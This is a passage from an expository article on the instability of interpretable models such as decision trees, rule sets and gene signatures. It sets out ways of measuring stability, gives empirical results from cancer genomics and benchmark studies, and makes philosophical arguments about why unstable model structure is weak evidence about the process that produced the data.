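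Bertsimas and Digalakis also checked how the distance responds to larger changes. When they randomly shifted the thresholds of a fitted tree, the average distance rose linearly, from 1.5 per cent for shifts of up to 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent for shifts of up to 100 per cent. When they replaced a growing share of the training cases and refitted the tree, the distance tended to rise but sometimes fell. They attributed the falls to the instability of trees, since replacing more cases does not always produce a tree that differs more from the original.

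### Comparing the regions of a tree

Dwyer and Holte proposed region stability as a compromise between comparing two trees' predictions and comparing their structure. Each leaf of a tree defines a region of possible cases. Two regions are equivalent if the paths to their leaves contain the same tests, in any order, and the leaves predict the same class. Region stability is the probability that a randomly chosen case lands in equivalent regions of the two trees.

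The trees that Dwyer and Holte fitted to 106 and 107 cases have only one region in common. If 5 out of 100 test cases fall into that region, the region stability is 0.05. Region stability matches leaves by structure and weights each one by its share of the test cases, so a leaf that holds 40 per cent of them counts far more than one that holds 1 per cent. In the path distance, a leaf's influence depends instead on the ranges it covers.

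Dwyer and Holte treat two thresholds as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance, which the analyst sets as a percentage of the variable's range. They allow this difference because C4.5, the program they used, can place a threshold only at a value that occurs in the training data, and two slightly different samples may not contain the same value. Their experiments used tolerances of 0, 5 and 10 per cent. They also drop redundant tests, so a path that requires a value to be at most 3 and then at most 1 counts only as "at most 1".

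Region stability can change abruptly with the tolerance. For the trees that split age at 50 and at 60, it is 0 at a tolerance of 5 per cent and 1 at 10 per cent. If an analyst reports only one of these figures, the choice of tolerance has in effect determined the result.

Wang and colleagues instead define regions as equivalent if the leaves contain the same cases, even if different questions lead to them. In their example, the leaf with cases 1, 2 and 3 depends on one variable in the first tree and on another in the second. Two trees can therefore count as identical even when one splits on surrogates for the other's variables. This definition suits a doctor who wants to know whether the groups of patients stay the same, but not an engineer who has to decide which gauge to watch. They also object that region stability is uninformative for trees with no identical regions, no matter how much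 their leaves overlap, and propose a measure that takes partial overlap into account.

The table below shows three measures for four pairs of trees. Agreement and region stability use uniformly drawn inputs, region stability has a tolerance of 5 per cent, and λ is 2D. In the last pair, both trees predict illness only if age and blood pressure are both above 50. One tree splits on age first and the other on blood pressure first, and each splits on the second variable only if the first is above 50.

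| Pair of trees | Agreement | Path distance | Region stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at 50; age at 60 | 90% | 1.25% | 0 |
| Age at 50; blood pressure at 50 | 50% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Age at 50; the same split with the classes reversed | 0% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Equivalent trees with two splits each | 100% | 1.6% | 0.25 |

No single measure separates all four pairs sensibly. In the third pair, one tree predicts illness for the old and the other for the young, yet the path distance is no larger than for the second pair, because the program matches the two "ill" leaves despite their opposite age ranges. Agreement shows the reversal clearly. In the fourth pair, the trees make identical predictions for every possible patient, but both structural measures count them as different. The path distance ignores the order of the questions within a path, but here the order also changes which paths exist, so one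 tree has a leaf for everyone aged 50 or under and the other has a leaf for everyone with a blood pressure of 50 or under.

### Comparing lists of variables

For sparse linear models, analysts often compare only the lists of selected variables. They can do the same for trees and rule sets, but this ignores thresholds and order. For example, four refits of a procedure that chooses from ten variables might select {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 7}.

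Every model uses three variables, so the models would look perfectly stable if compared only by size. Guidotti and Ruggieri warn that comparing variable counts can be misleading, because two models can use the same number of variables but very different ones.

A common alternative is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of variables that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. The first two lists share two of their four distinct variables, which gives 0.5. The first and third share one of five, which gives 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, three score 0.5 and three score 0.2, so the average is 0.35.

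Part of this overlap would occur by chance, and chance overlap grows with the length of the lists. Two lists of three variables drawn at random from ten have an average Jaccard index of 0.20. Two random lists of nine must share at least eight variables, and their index averages 0.82. An analyst comparing a procedure that selects three variables with one that selects nine could easily conclude that the second is more stable when its lists are only longer.

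Nogueira and colleagues examined 15 measures from earlier research and found that none met all five of their requirements. A measure should work for lists of different lengths, fall as the selections vary more, have fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all lists are identical, and have a constant expected value when the selections are random. They proposed an index that meets all five:

index = 1 − (average variance of selection) / [(k/d) × (1 − k/d)],

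where d is the number of available variables and k is the average number selected. A variable that appears in a share p of M refits has a selection variance of M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p). This is zero if the procedure always or never selects the variable.

In the example, variable 1 is in every list and variables 8 to 10 are in none, so their variances are zero. Variable 2 is in three of the four lists, and variables 3 to 7 are in one each. Each of these six has a variance of 4/3 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25. The average variance over all ten variables is 1.5/10 = 0.15. Random selection would give 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the index is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 0.29.

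The index is 1 if all lists are identical and averages 0 if the selections are random. It is a special case of Fleiss' kappa, which measures how well several doctors agree when they sort patients into categories. Here the refits correspond to the doctors and the variables to the patients. Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from research on such agreement, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

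They also give a formula for confidence intervals. For the four lists, the approximate 95 per cent interval is 0.08 to 0.49, so four refits are too few to tell poor stability from moderate stability. More refits narrow the interval but add no new patients. If all the bootstrap samples come from one unusual data set, the interval can be narrow but far from the value that another data set would give.

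The index also depends on the number of available variables. If the same four lists came from 1,000 variables instead of ten, it would be 0.50. This increase is statistically reasonable, because the same overlap is much less likely by chance among 1,000 variables. But adding hundreds of irrelevant columns that the procedure never selects also raises the score, even though the models stay the same.

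A single number also does not show which variables are stable. In the example the index is poor, yet variable 1 is in every model. The R function in stablelearner therefore reports how often each variable appears, along with the thresholds. In its own example, the function refits a tree to each of 500 subsamples of the iris data. Petal width appears in 98.2 per cent of the trees, petal length in 96.4 per cent, and the two sepal measurements in none.

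Both indices also treat surrogates as different variables. Suppose variables 3, 4 and 7 are measurements of the same hormone by three laboratories. The first, second and fourth models then contain the same information, but their third variables count as a disagreement. If the analyst treats the three measurements as one variable, the average Jaccard index rises from 0.35 to 0.60 and the corrected index from 0.29 to 0.47. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem. Grouping is reasonable if the reader wants to know whether the hormone matters, but the original scores are more relevant to a hospital deciding which laboratory to pay.

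### Comparing rankings of importance

Feature importances rank the variables, but checking only which variables two lists share ignores their order. Gan and colleagues used three measures to compare the top K variables in two rankings. The simplest is the Jaccard index of the two top-K lists. Average overlap averages the fraction of variables shared by the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top K. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of variables appear in the same order in both rankings.

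Suppose a model ranks age first, blood pressure second and weight third, and a refit swaps the first two. The top-three lists contain the same variables, so their Jaccard index is 1. The first-ranked variable differs, but the top two and top three contain the same variables, so the average overlap is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the refit had swapped the last two variables instead, the average overlap would be 0.83 and the other two scores would stay the same. Average overlap is therefore the better choice when the top of the ranking matters most to readers.

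All three measures ignore the size of the importances. A swap between variables with importances of 0.50 and 0.49 counts as much as a swap between variables with importances of 0.90 and 0.10, although only the second would be surprising given those values.

Sparse models also leave most variables tied at zero importance. If a tree uses three of 40 variables and the analyst compares the top ten, the other seven places go to variables the tree doesn't use. A program that breaks ties by column order will fill those places with largely the same variables after every refit, so the rankings will look stable even if all three variables in the tree have changed.

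## How unstable are interpretable models in practice?

Published measurements range from almost complete agreement between refits to almost none. Some of the lowest figures come from cancer research, where different teams produced short gene lists that predicted the same outcome but shared hardly any genes.

### Gene lists for breast cancer

In the early 2000s, several groups used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once, to predict the course of breast cancer. They looked for a signature, a list of genes whose activity in the tumour is associated with a good or bad outcome. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues ranked genes by how strongly their activity correlated with the outcome in 78 patients and built a classifier from the top 70. This well-known signature also predicted survival in a later set of 295 tumours and became a commercial test.

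Gene signatures for breast cancer outcome barely overlapped between research groups. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, found that one group's list of 456 genes shared 17 with a list of 231 from van 't Veer and colleagues, and only two with a third group's list.

These groups had studied different patients with different chips and methods, which might have explained the mismatch. Ein-Dor and colleagues removed those differences by reanalysing only the data of van 't Veer and colleagues, which covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes. They repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients, ranked the genes and kept the top 70. Any two draws share at least 58 patients, yet two lists shared on average only 33.7 of their 70 genes. When they drew the 77 patients with replacement, as in a bootstrap sample, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

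Two random lists of 70 would share less than one gene, so the rankings contained some information. On the chance-corrected index of Nogueira and colleagues, the two overlaps correspond to about 0.48 and 0.16, and the second value is poor. Lists from two fresh groups of patients would probably agree even less, because any two bootstrap samples share about 30 of the roughly 53 different patients in each.

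The instability arose because many genes were nearly tied in their correlation with survival. Ein-Dor and colleagues found that 1,234 of the 5,852 genes correlated with survival, at a false discovery rate of about 10 per cent. The top genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, and in samples of 77 patients, each correlation varied by about 0.1 from one sample to the next. Even a gene ranked around 1,000th had some chance of reaching the top 70 in another sample.

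Ein-Dor and colleagues also divided the ranked genes into consecutive groups of 70 and built a classifier from each group. Seven of the lower groups predicted as well as the top 70, including the group of genes ranked 701 to 770. They then split the patients at random 1,000 times into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70 per cent of the splits, at least one lower group made no more errors than the top group. This result is less secure than the finding that the gene lists shift. One patient is 5 per cent of a test set of 19, and 5,852 genes make more than 80 groups, so some groups could match the top one by luck.

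In 2006, Ein-Dor's group estimated that a robust gene list would require thousands of patients. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast-cancer data sets from the same type of microarray, 1,372 samples in all. The overlap between independently developed signatures rose linearly with the number of samples but had reached only 16.56 per cent at 600. If the line started at zero and continued, an overlap of 50 per cent would require about 1,800 samples, which fits the earlier estimate. The predictions converged with far fewer samples. At 300, the outcomes that different signatures predicted agreed 94.61 per cent of the time.

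### Signatures made of random genes

If so many lists predict survival, a list's success is weak evidence that the particular genes on it are important. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this with three signatures that had no plausible connection to cancer, taken from a study of laughter after meals, a study of where skin cells sit on the body, and the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 Dutch breast-cancer patients.

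Venet and colleagues compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene lists of the same length. Only 18 of the 47 did better than the best 5 per cent of the random lists, according to the main text (the abstract implies 19). Eleven did worse than the median random list. Among random lists of more than 100 genes, over 90 per cent were associated with survival at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

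They proposed that most of these genes reflect how fast the tumour's cells are dividing. They built an index of cell division from the 1 per cent of genes whose activity in healthy tissues most closely followed that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA. In the tumours, 58 per cent of all genes on the microarray correlated with this index. After they adjusted the data for it, almost all of the association with survival disappeared for both published and random signatures. Thousands of genes were therefore partial surrogates for the rate of cell division, which is why such different lists predicted survival about equally well.

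Later work has qualified these results without overturning them. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) objects that the three unrelated signatures had only weak effects, with patients in the worse group dying at 1.8 to 2.4 times the rate of the others. It also objects that Venet and colleagues tested the signatures in only one group of patients and counted associations in either direction, although a biological signature predicts a particular direction.

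The first two objections are reasonable. A random list is more likely to succeed if it may predict either longer or shorter survival. But Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparison in a second group of nearly 400 patients. The associations were weaker there. About half of 1,890 gene lists from all areas of biomedicine were associated with the outcome, compared with 67 per cent for survival in the Dutch patients. The published signatures still did no better against random ones, and only about 30 per cent of them beat the best 5 per cent of random lists.

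How often random gene signatures are associated with outcome also depends on the disease. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2014) reports that, of more than five million random signatures, only 1,138 were associated with outcome in each of three groups of patients, and none of those was in a fourth. This test was stricter than the one in breast cancer because a signature had to succeed in several groups, but fewer than one in 4,000 passed even the first three. For breast cancer, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) supports the original finding with 48,000 new random signatures, but it used the same Dutch patients, so it confirms the calculation without showing that the finding holds for other patients.

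### Trees, rules and linear models compared

Gene data are an extreme case, with thousands of variables and often fewer than a hundred patients. Guidotti and Ruggieri used ten public data sets that are more typical, with 208 to 581,012 cases and 14 to 166 variables. They fitted two kinds of decision tree, two kinds of rule set and three kinds of linear model, and compared which variables each of the 50 refits used. Linear models were the most stable, and decision trees were among the least stable. The order was roughly reversed for accuracy, so Guidotti and Ruggieri concluded that analysts have to trade stability against accuracy.

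Part of this contrast follows from the choice of models. Ordinary linear regression and ridge regression keep every variable, so their lists of variables match almost automatically. Of the three linear models, only the lasso selects variables, and it ran with the software's default penalty on every data set. One of the two tree programs ran with default settings that let a tree grow until its leaves are pure, which usually makes it far too large to read. The overall comparison ranks the methods against one another, so it shows that trees were less stable than linear models in this test but not how often a typical tree changed.

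Comparisons within one type of model are more useful. When Guidotti and Ruggieri applied a simple filter to discard variables before fitting, the resulting models used a more consistent set of variables. They reran the filter on each training set, so this gain already accounts for any instability in the filter. Models that overfitted less also tended to be more stable.

Guidotti and Ruggieri also varied the minimum group size that a tree could split, from two cases to half the data set. Trees that were larger on average also varied more in size from one refit to the next, partly because a tree with three nodes has little room to vary. This result doesn't show whether the small trees used the same splits each time.

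### Rankings of importance on 26 data sets

Gan and colleagues ran a broader test on 13 data sets for classification and 13 for regression. They split each data set at random 100 times and fitted every method to 70 per cent of the cases, so any two training sets shared about 70 per cent of their cases. They then compared the ten most important variables from each fit by average overlap. The methods included ridge regression, decision trees, random forests (which average many trees), neural networks, and techniques that calculate importances after a model is fitted.

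The same method often ranked the variables differently on different training sets. In a data set on DNA sequencing, all but one method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every data set. On average, random forests gave the most stable importances, while neural networks and Shapley values (which divide each prediction among the variables) gave the least stable. Gan and colleagues concluded that simple models are not reliably more stable than complex ones.

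That conclusion needs some care because the decision trees again ran with default settings, so they were not the small trees that people actually read. Ties at zero may also have inflated the one high score in the DNA data, above 0.9, which belongs to a random forest with permutation importance. Such ties can inflate scores for sparse models too. When a forest has thousands of variables, shuffling one may change no predictions, leaving its importance at zero.

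Gan and colleagues also compared different methods on the same training set. In classification, the average overlap between two methods' rankings was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, and about 0.4 between tree-based methods. Ridge-penalised logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both fit a linear equation with all the variables, assigned 91.7 per cent of test cases to the same class, but the average overlap of their rankings was 0.34. Two analysts who each chose one of these methods would therefore predict nearly the same outcomes but report different variables as important.

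Average overlap does not correct for chance, which makes these scores hard to compare across data sets. For two random rankings of d variables, the expected average overlap of the top ten is 5.5/d, provided that d is at least ten:

| Data set | Variables | Average overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 0.42 |
| Dry beans | 16 | 0.34 |
| Spam email | 57 | 0.10 |
| Tumour types | 13,244 | Below 0.001 |

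A score of 0.34 would therefore be no evidence of stability for the beans but would be far above chance for the tumours. Gan and colleagues found higher stability in regression than in classification, and chance may account for part of the difference. Three of the four regression data sets they single out as more stable have 13 variables or fewer. But chance does not explain everything, since most methods scored around 0.9 on the wine data.

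Finally, Gan and colleagues tested whether more accurate models give more stable importances. Within each data set, they fitted a line to the accuracy and stability of the different methods. After correction for multiple tests, the slope was significant in only two of the 13 classification data sets and two of the 13 regression data sets. One of those four slopes arose because the neural networks scored near zero on both measures. Across data sets, no method was significantly more stable where it was more accurate. (Two sentences in the appendix assert the opposite, but the p-values next to them support the main text.)

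Each of these lines is based on only about a dozen points, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Stability can be high even when accuracy is low, as with the wine data, where accuracy was only about 0.5.

### Measurements of structure

Importance rankings leave out most of what a person reads in a model, such as its questions and thresholds. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures structure. Its model, CALM, adds up one contribution per variable, which the reader can look up on a curve. A variable may have several curves, and a small tree, at most two questions deep, determines which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off.

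Across variables from 24 data sets, the whole tree was the same in all five refits for 71 per cent of variables, and in at least four for 81 per cent. Bootstrap samples lowered these shares by only one to three percentage points. Thresholds also changed little, typically varying by 0.08 of the variable's standard deviation among rules that appeared in at least three of the five refits.

These figures look much better than those for gene lists, but variables without a tree raise them considerably. The procedure considers a tree only for variables whose effect depends on other variables at least as much as the median variable's does, so about half never get one. If the same half goes without a tree in every refit, those variables supply 50 of the 71 percentage points, and only 42 per cent of the remaining variables (21 out of 50) have the same tree every time.

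The percentages also describe single variables, not whole models. The data sets average about 16 variables, so if 29 per cent of them change in at least one of five refits, a reader comparing all five models would find about four or five variables whose trees did not match.

In *Physiology-Informed Sparse Identification of Dynamic Crop Models*, Verburg, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) measured structure in a different kind of model, an equation for how fast potato tubers grow. Their procedure starts with a library of candidate terms, such as temperature, soil moisture and products of the two, then repeatedly removes the weakest term and refits the rest until only a few are left. A detailed crop simulator generated the data, which covered 12 growing seasons for five potato varieties. The researchers left out each season in turn and compared the terms in the resulting 12 equations using the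 Jaccard index.

One of the three versions used only the weather, soil moisture and accumulated temperature. The other two added the plant's leaf area, which was measured in one and predicted by a second equation in the other. Each version had four libraries, which allowed products of up to one, two, three or four factors. The table gives the median Jaccard index over all pairs of equations.

| Factors per term | Candidate terms without / with leaf area | No leaf area | Measured leaf area | Predicted leaf area |
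|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 10 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Up to 2 | 15 / 30 | 1.000 | 0.636 | 1.000 |
| Up to 3 | 35 / 70 | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.882 |
| Up to 4 | 70 / 140 | 0.636 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Without leaf area, the overlap was perfect for the two small libraries and much lower for the two large ones. In the two versions with leaf area, however, the smallest library gave the lowest overlap. Moving to products of two factors more than halved the prediction error in both versions, and the overlap rose. A plausible reason is that the larger library contained terms that clearly fitted better than the alternatives, which made the choice easier.

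Verburg and colleagues attribute the changes in the equations mainly to correlation among the candidate terms. The different equations still gave similar growth rates. With up to three factors and no leaf area, the rates typically differed by about 9 per cent of the variation in growth rate over the season. A plant breeder could therefore rely on the growth curve more than on any one term in the equation.

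This was a mild test because any two equations were fitted to data that shared 10 of the 12 seasons, and the simulated data had no measurement error. Real field data would probably make the choice of terms less stable. The procedure also chose the number of terms separately for each equation, so some of the mismatch comes from differences in equation length rather than from one term replacing another.

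### Conditions that go with instability

The clearest cases of instability have correlated variables. In the breast cancer data, more than half of the measured genes were correlated with one index of cell division. In the potato data, Verburg and colleagues had removed several weather variables that were nearly duplicates, but the products of the remaining ones were still correlated. Neither study varied the correlation alone, so neither shows how much of the instability it caused. Their results are consistent with the theory that surrogates produce near ties.

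Rich model classes also tend to be less stable, because they offer more candidates. Larger trees varied more in size than smaller ones, and discarding variables before fitting made the selection more consistent. But the potato equations show that the effect of adding candidates depends on how good they are. Adding ones about as good as the current best creates instability, while adding one that is clearly better can reduce it.

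Differences between candidates are harder to detect when there are few cases per variable. This explains why Kim's signatures overlapped more as the number of samples grew. Most methods that Gan and colleagues tested were also less stable on data sets with very many variables. But the ratio of cases to variables does not reliably predict stability on a particular data set. Ridge-penalised logistic regression had an average overlap of 0.806 on tumour-type data with 761 samples and 13,244 genes, but only 0.224 on the DNA data, which also have more variables than cases. Gan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers measure stability on their own data and report it alongside accuracy.

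## Why does instability undermine what a model reveals?

In the late 1970s, Breiman studied delays in criminal cases in Colorado. He grew a large decision tree to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing and explained it to an audience of the state's judges. One of its splits was on District N, where cases took longer. As he left, Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

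The judge treated one line of a fitted model as a fact about the courts. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define the field by this kind of use, in which people fit models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. They add that these relationships are generally not causal. District N might have had slow judges or more complicated cases. Instability casts doubt even on the weaker claim that the district was one of the main things that distinguished slow cases.

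### From the model to the process

The argument from instability has five steps:

1. Someone who treats a model's structure as a finding infers something about the process that produced the data, such as how courts handle cases.
2. Deleting a few cases from the training data does not change that process. The courts worked the same way whether or not a clerk later mislaid thirty files.
3. If the structure changes when those cases are missing, it depended partly on which cases happened to be in the sample.
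4. The same process could therefore easily have produced a different structure, and a somewhat different process could have produced this one.
5. Seeing one fitted structure is therefore weak evidence about the process.

This argument applies even to models that are easy to read. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The model may approximate the process badly, or people may misdescribe what the model has learned. A small tree nearly eliminates the second kind, since anyone can check its variables and thresholds, but instability is a problem of the first kind. Bertsimas and Digalakis ask how interpretable an unstable model can be, and argue that a model that changes vastly after a slight change in the data cannot provide trustworthy knowledge of the underlying problem. The unstable model is just as readable, but reading it teaches people little about anything except the model.

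The second step also applies to arbitrary decisions about how much data to collect. In *Stability*, Yu (2013) describes experiments in which researchers scanned people's brains as they watched film clips, to learn which visual features drive each small region of the visual cortex. The researchers collected about two hours of data, but they could reasonably have stopped ten minutes earlier or later. Yu argues that the list of features should not depend on that decision, so it should stay the same when a small share of the data is removed. Murdoch and colleagues similarly say that analysts should not interpret the coefficients of a sparse linear model if small perturbations change which variables are in the equation.

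A rare but real effect can produce an unstable split, which may seem to contradict the third step. Suppose that four of a thousand patients swallowed a certain poison and all four died. A tree may split on the poison, but if two of those patients are missing from the data, the group may fall below the minimum size for a leaf and the split will disappear, even though the poison is deadly. Here the finding is credible because of the four deaths and what doctors know about poisons, and a doctor can weigh that evidence without the tree. Still, an analyst who ignores every unstable split will miss some real effects. Yu accepts a similar drawback because caution may even be desirable when so many scientists claim too much.

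### How much one tree should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence is. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose either test A or test B is the stronger predictor of an illness, and a doctor considers both equally likely. The doctor then sees a tree with B at the top.

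If B ranks first in 55 per cent of samples when it is stronger and in 45 per cent when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 55/45, or about 1.2. The probability that B is stronger rises from 50 to 55 per cent, so the doctor has learned almost nothing. If the two figures are 95 and 5 per cent, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 95 per cent, even though the printed tree could look the same in both cases.

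The table gives more examples, including a doctor who starts out thinking that B is probably weaker.

| B on top if stronger / if weaker | Belief that B is stronger, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 55% | 12% |
| 69% / 31% | 69% | 20% |
| 84% / 16% | 84% | 37% |
| 95% / 5% | 95% | 68% |
| 100% / 100% | 50% | 10% |

The last row shows Turney's case of a procedure that ignores the data. Here the procedure always puts B on top, so its output should not change anyone's mind about the process that generated the data. A stable structure is therefore good evidence only if the procedure would have returned a different structure had that process been different.

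Under the normal approximation used earlier for two competing splits, B wins 55 per cent of the time when the true gap between the tests is about an eighth of its standard error. For B to win 95 per cent of the time, the gap has to be about 1.6 standard errors, 13 times as large. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so moving from the first row to the fourth would take about 170 times as many patients.

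Instability also limits how often a single model can be right. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, make this point about rankings of feature importance. Whatever the true ranking is, a refit cannot match it more often than it matches the most common ranking. Calculating this limit does not require knowing the true ranking. For example, if the most common top three variables appear in 30 per cent of samples, a single model has at most a 30 per cent chance of having the correct top three.

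An unstable result can still be useful when there are many candidates. Suppose that one of 40 genes has the strongest link to a disease, and that a procedure finds it in 30 per cent of samples and otherwise picks one of the other 39 at random. The analysis raises the selected gene's chance of being the right one from 2.5 per cent to 30 per cent. That helps a laboratory that can test only a few genes, but a researcher who announces that the selected gene has the strongest link will be wrong 70 per cent of the time.

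The same arithmetic explains why Turney thought an unstable procedure was useless for monitoring a factory. Suppose that one new batch in ten has a real fault, and that the tree changes for 90 per cent of those batches. If it also changes for 60 per cent of the batches without a fault, a changed tree raises the probability of a fault only from 10 to 14 per cent. If it changes for just 5 per cent of them, the probability rises to 67 per cent, and an engineer has good reason to inspect the machines.

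### Beliefs that could easily have been false

Philosophers have a related worry about beliefs that are true only by luck. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock and correctly concludes that it is noon, unaware that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and the person has good reasons for it, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one popular explanation, the safety condition, which holds that people know something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. If the person had looked a few minutes earlier, the same method would have produced a false belief.

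A doctor who reads an unstable tree seems to be in a similar position. Suppose B really is the stronger test and the tree has B at the top. If the hospital had enrolled a few different patients, the tree might have had A at the top, and the doctor would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

But this comparison works only for some versions of the condition. The philosopher Ernest Sosa's version considers only the belief in question, and requires that it would be true if the person were to hold it. The doctor's belief that B is stronger meets this requirement trivially. A different sample would not change which test is stronger, so whenever the doctor believes that B is stronger, the belief is true. The danger is that a different sample might have led the doctor to believe that A is stronger.

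Broader versions of the condition cover this case. The encyclopedia gives the example of Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card says that oranges are fruits, and the second says that America is a province of Australia. Under one of Timothy Williamson's formulations, Pat does not know that oranges are fruits, because the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else. Duncan Pritchard proposes a similar extension for truths that could not have been otherwise, such as those of mathematics. Reading the top variable off an unstable tree is much like drawing a card from Pat's hat, although a tree-growing program is more likely than a random draw to give a true answer.

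The analogy has other limits. Russell's clock is stable, since it always shows twelve o'clock. The safety condition rules out both methods that give changing answers and methods that always give the same wrong answer, but refitting a model many times can expose only the first kind.

Williamson's version also does not allow for degrees. One false belief in a sufficiently similar case rules out knowledge, so a tree that would mislead the doctor in 5 per cent of samples could fail along with one that would do so in 45 per cent. That difference matters a great deal for practical decisions, and Bayes' rule accounts for it. Pritchard's version is more lenient because it tolerates a few errors in less similar cases.

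Philosophers also disagree about how narrowly to describe a method. Someone who sees a pencil on a desk from close up knows that it is there, but would only be guessing from across a large room. Williamson therefore treats looking from nearby and from far away as different methods. Analysts face the same choice when they decide what to test. Decision trees are unstable in general, but the top split of the iris tree survives the deletion of any plant. It would be a mistake to dismiss that split because other trees are unstable, or to trust the lower splits because the top one is stable.

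Not everyone accepts that knowledge requires safety. Faria (2020) defends the condition against Kelp's counterexamples. The argument from instability doesn't depend on who is right, because Bayes' rule already shows how little an unstable structure should change a belief.

### Agreement between imperfect models

Scientists who build theoretical models have a similar way of telling findings from accidents. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, observed that every manageable model of a population contains false simplifications, so a result may come from the simplifications instead of the biology. He recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, which Levins called a robust theorem, that result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

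Levins's example of a robust theorem was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. He reached this result with one model with two distinct environments, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that added simple genetics.

His example of a fragile theorem was that populations with a high natural growth rate are smaller on average. It follows from a standard equation for population growth,

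dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate and K is the number that a changing environment can support. Another biologist had derived the same result from a model with many predators and prey. But in both models a high r also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which may not be true of real animals. The result can even reverse if a further cause of death removes a fixed share p of the population. With a constant K of 1,000 and p = 0.1, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which is 500 for r = 0.2 and 800 for r = 0.5. Levins concluded that biologists could not assert the theorem as a fact.

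Splits in a decision tree can be fragile in the same way. The result in Levins's case depends on a doubtful assumption, while a fragile split depends on a few particular patients. In both cases, a small change unrelated to the question reverses the answer.

A split that survives small changes in the training data has weaker support than one of Levins's theorems. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes how scientists "triangulate" on a result by determining it in several ways, as when two instruments detect the same object. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* defines robustness as support from multiple techniques with independent background assumptions. A review of Hudson's book *Seeing Things* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that independence is essential because separate methods are unlikely to produce the same error by chance. Refits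 of one model to parts of one data set are not independent in this sense, because they share most of their cases, the same measurement errors and the same fitting procedure.

Agreement among bootstrap trees can be misleading. Suppose that tests A and B are equally good in the population. In any one data set, one of them will look slightly better by chance, and bootstrap samples drawn from that data set will tend to favour it. Under the same normal approximation as before, the share of bootstrap samples in which B wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. In one data set out of ten, therefore, either A or B will win at least 95 per cent of the bootstrap samples. Because the samples all come from the same data set, an analyst cannot treat 500 bootstrap trees as 500 separate pieces of evidence and apply Bayes' rule to each in turn.

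Even when different theoretical models agree, philosophers dispute how much that agreement proves. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* summarises an argument by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni that agreement justifies more confidence because it shows that some of the models' false assumptions were not responsible for the result. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, replies that their argument relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that models cannot have. Schupbach also finds the usual formal accounts of independence unsatisfactory, and instead proposes an account of the value of diverse evidence based on explanation.

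If a model still splits on District N when it is refitted without thirty of the files, whichever thirty are removed, the analyst can rule out a few odd cases as the explanation for the split. Other explanations remain, such as a court clerk in District N who recorded the dates differently. Disagreement between refitted models is informative even when the models are not independent. If one refit leads a doctor to conclude that A is the stronger test and another that B is, at least one conclusion is wrong, however many patients the two refits share.

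### Would error bars be enough?

A statistician might object that this standard is too strict. Every estimate varies from sample to sample, even a simple average, and statisticians report an average with a margin of error instead of discarding it. On this view, unstable models need error bars but don't need to be rejected.

A range describes uncertainty well when the estimate varies smoothly. If a coefficient is 0.50 in one sample and 0.46 in another, every value in a range from 0.40 to 0.60 supports a similar conclusion. But no tree lies halfway between one that splits first on age and one that splits first on blood pressure. Yu makes the same point about variable selection, which returns a set of variables and so can only change abruptly from one set to another. This is also why one method for choosing variables uses bootstrap samples smaller than the original data set.

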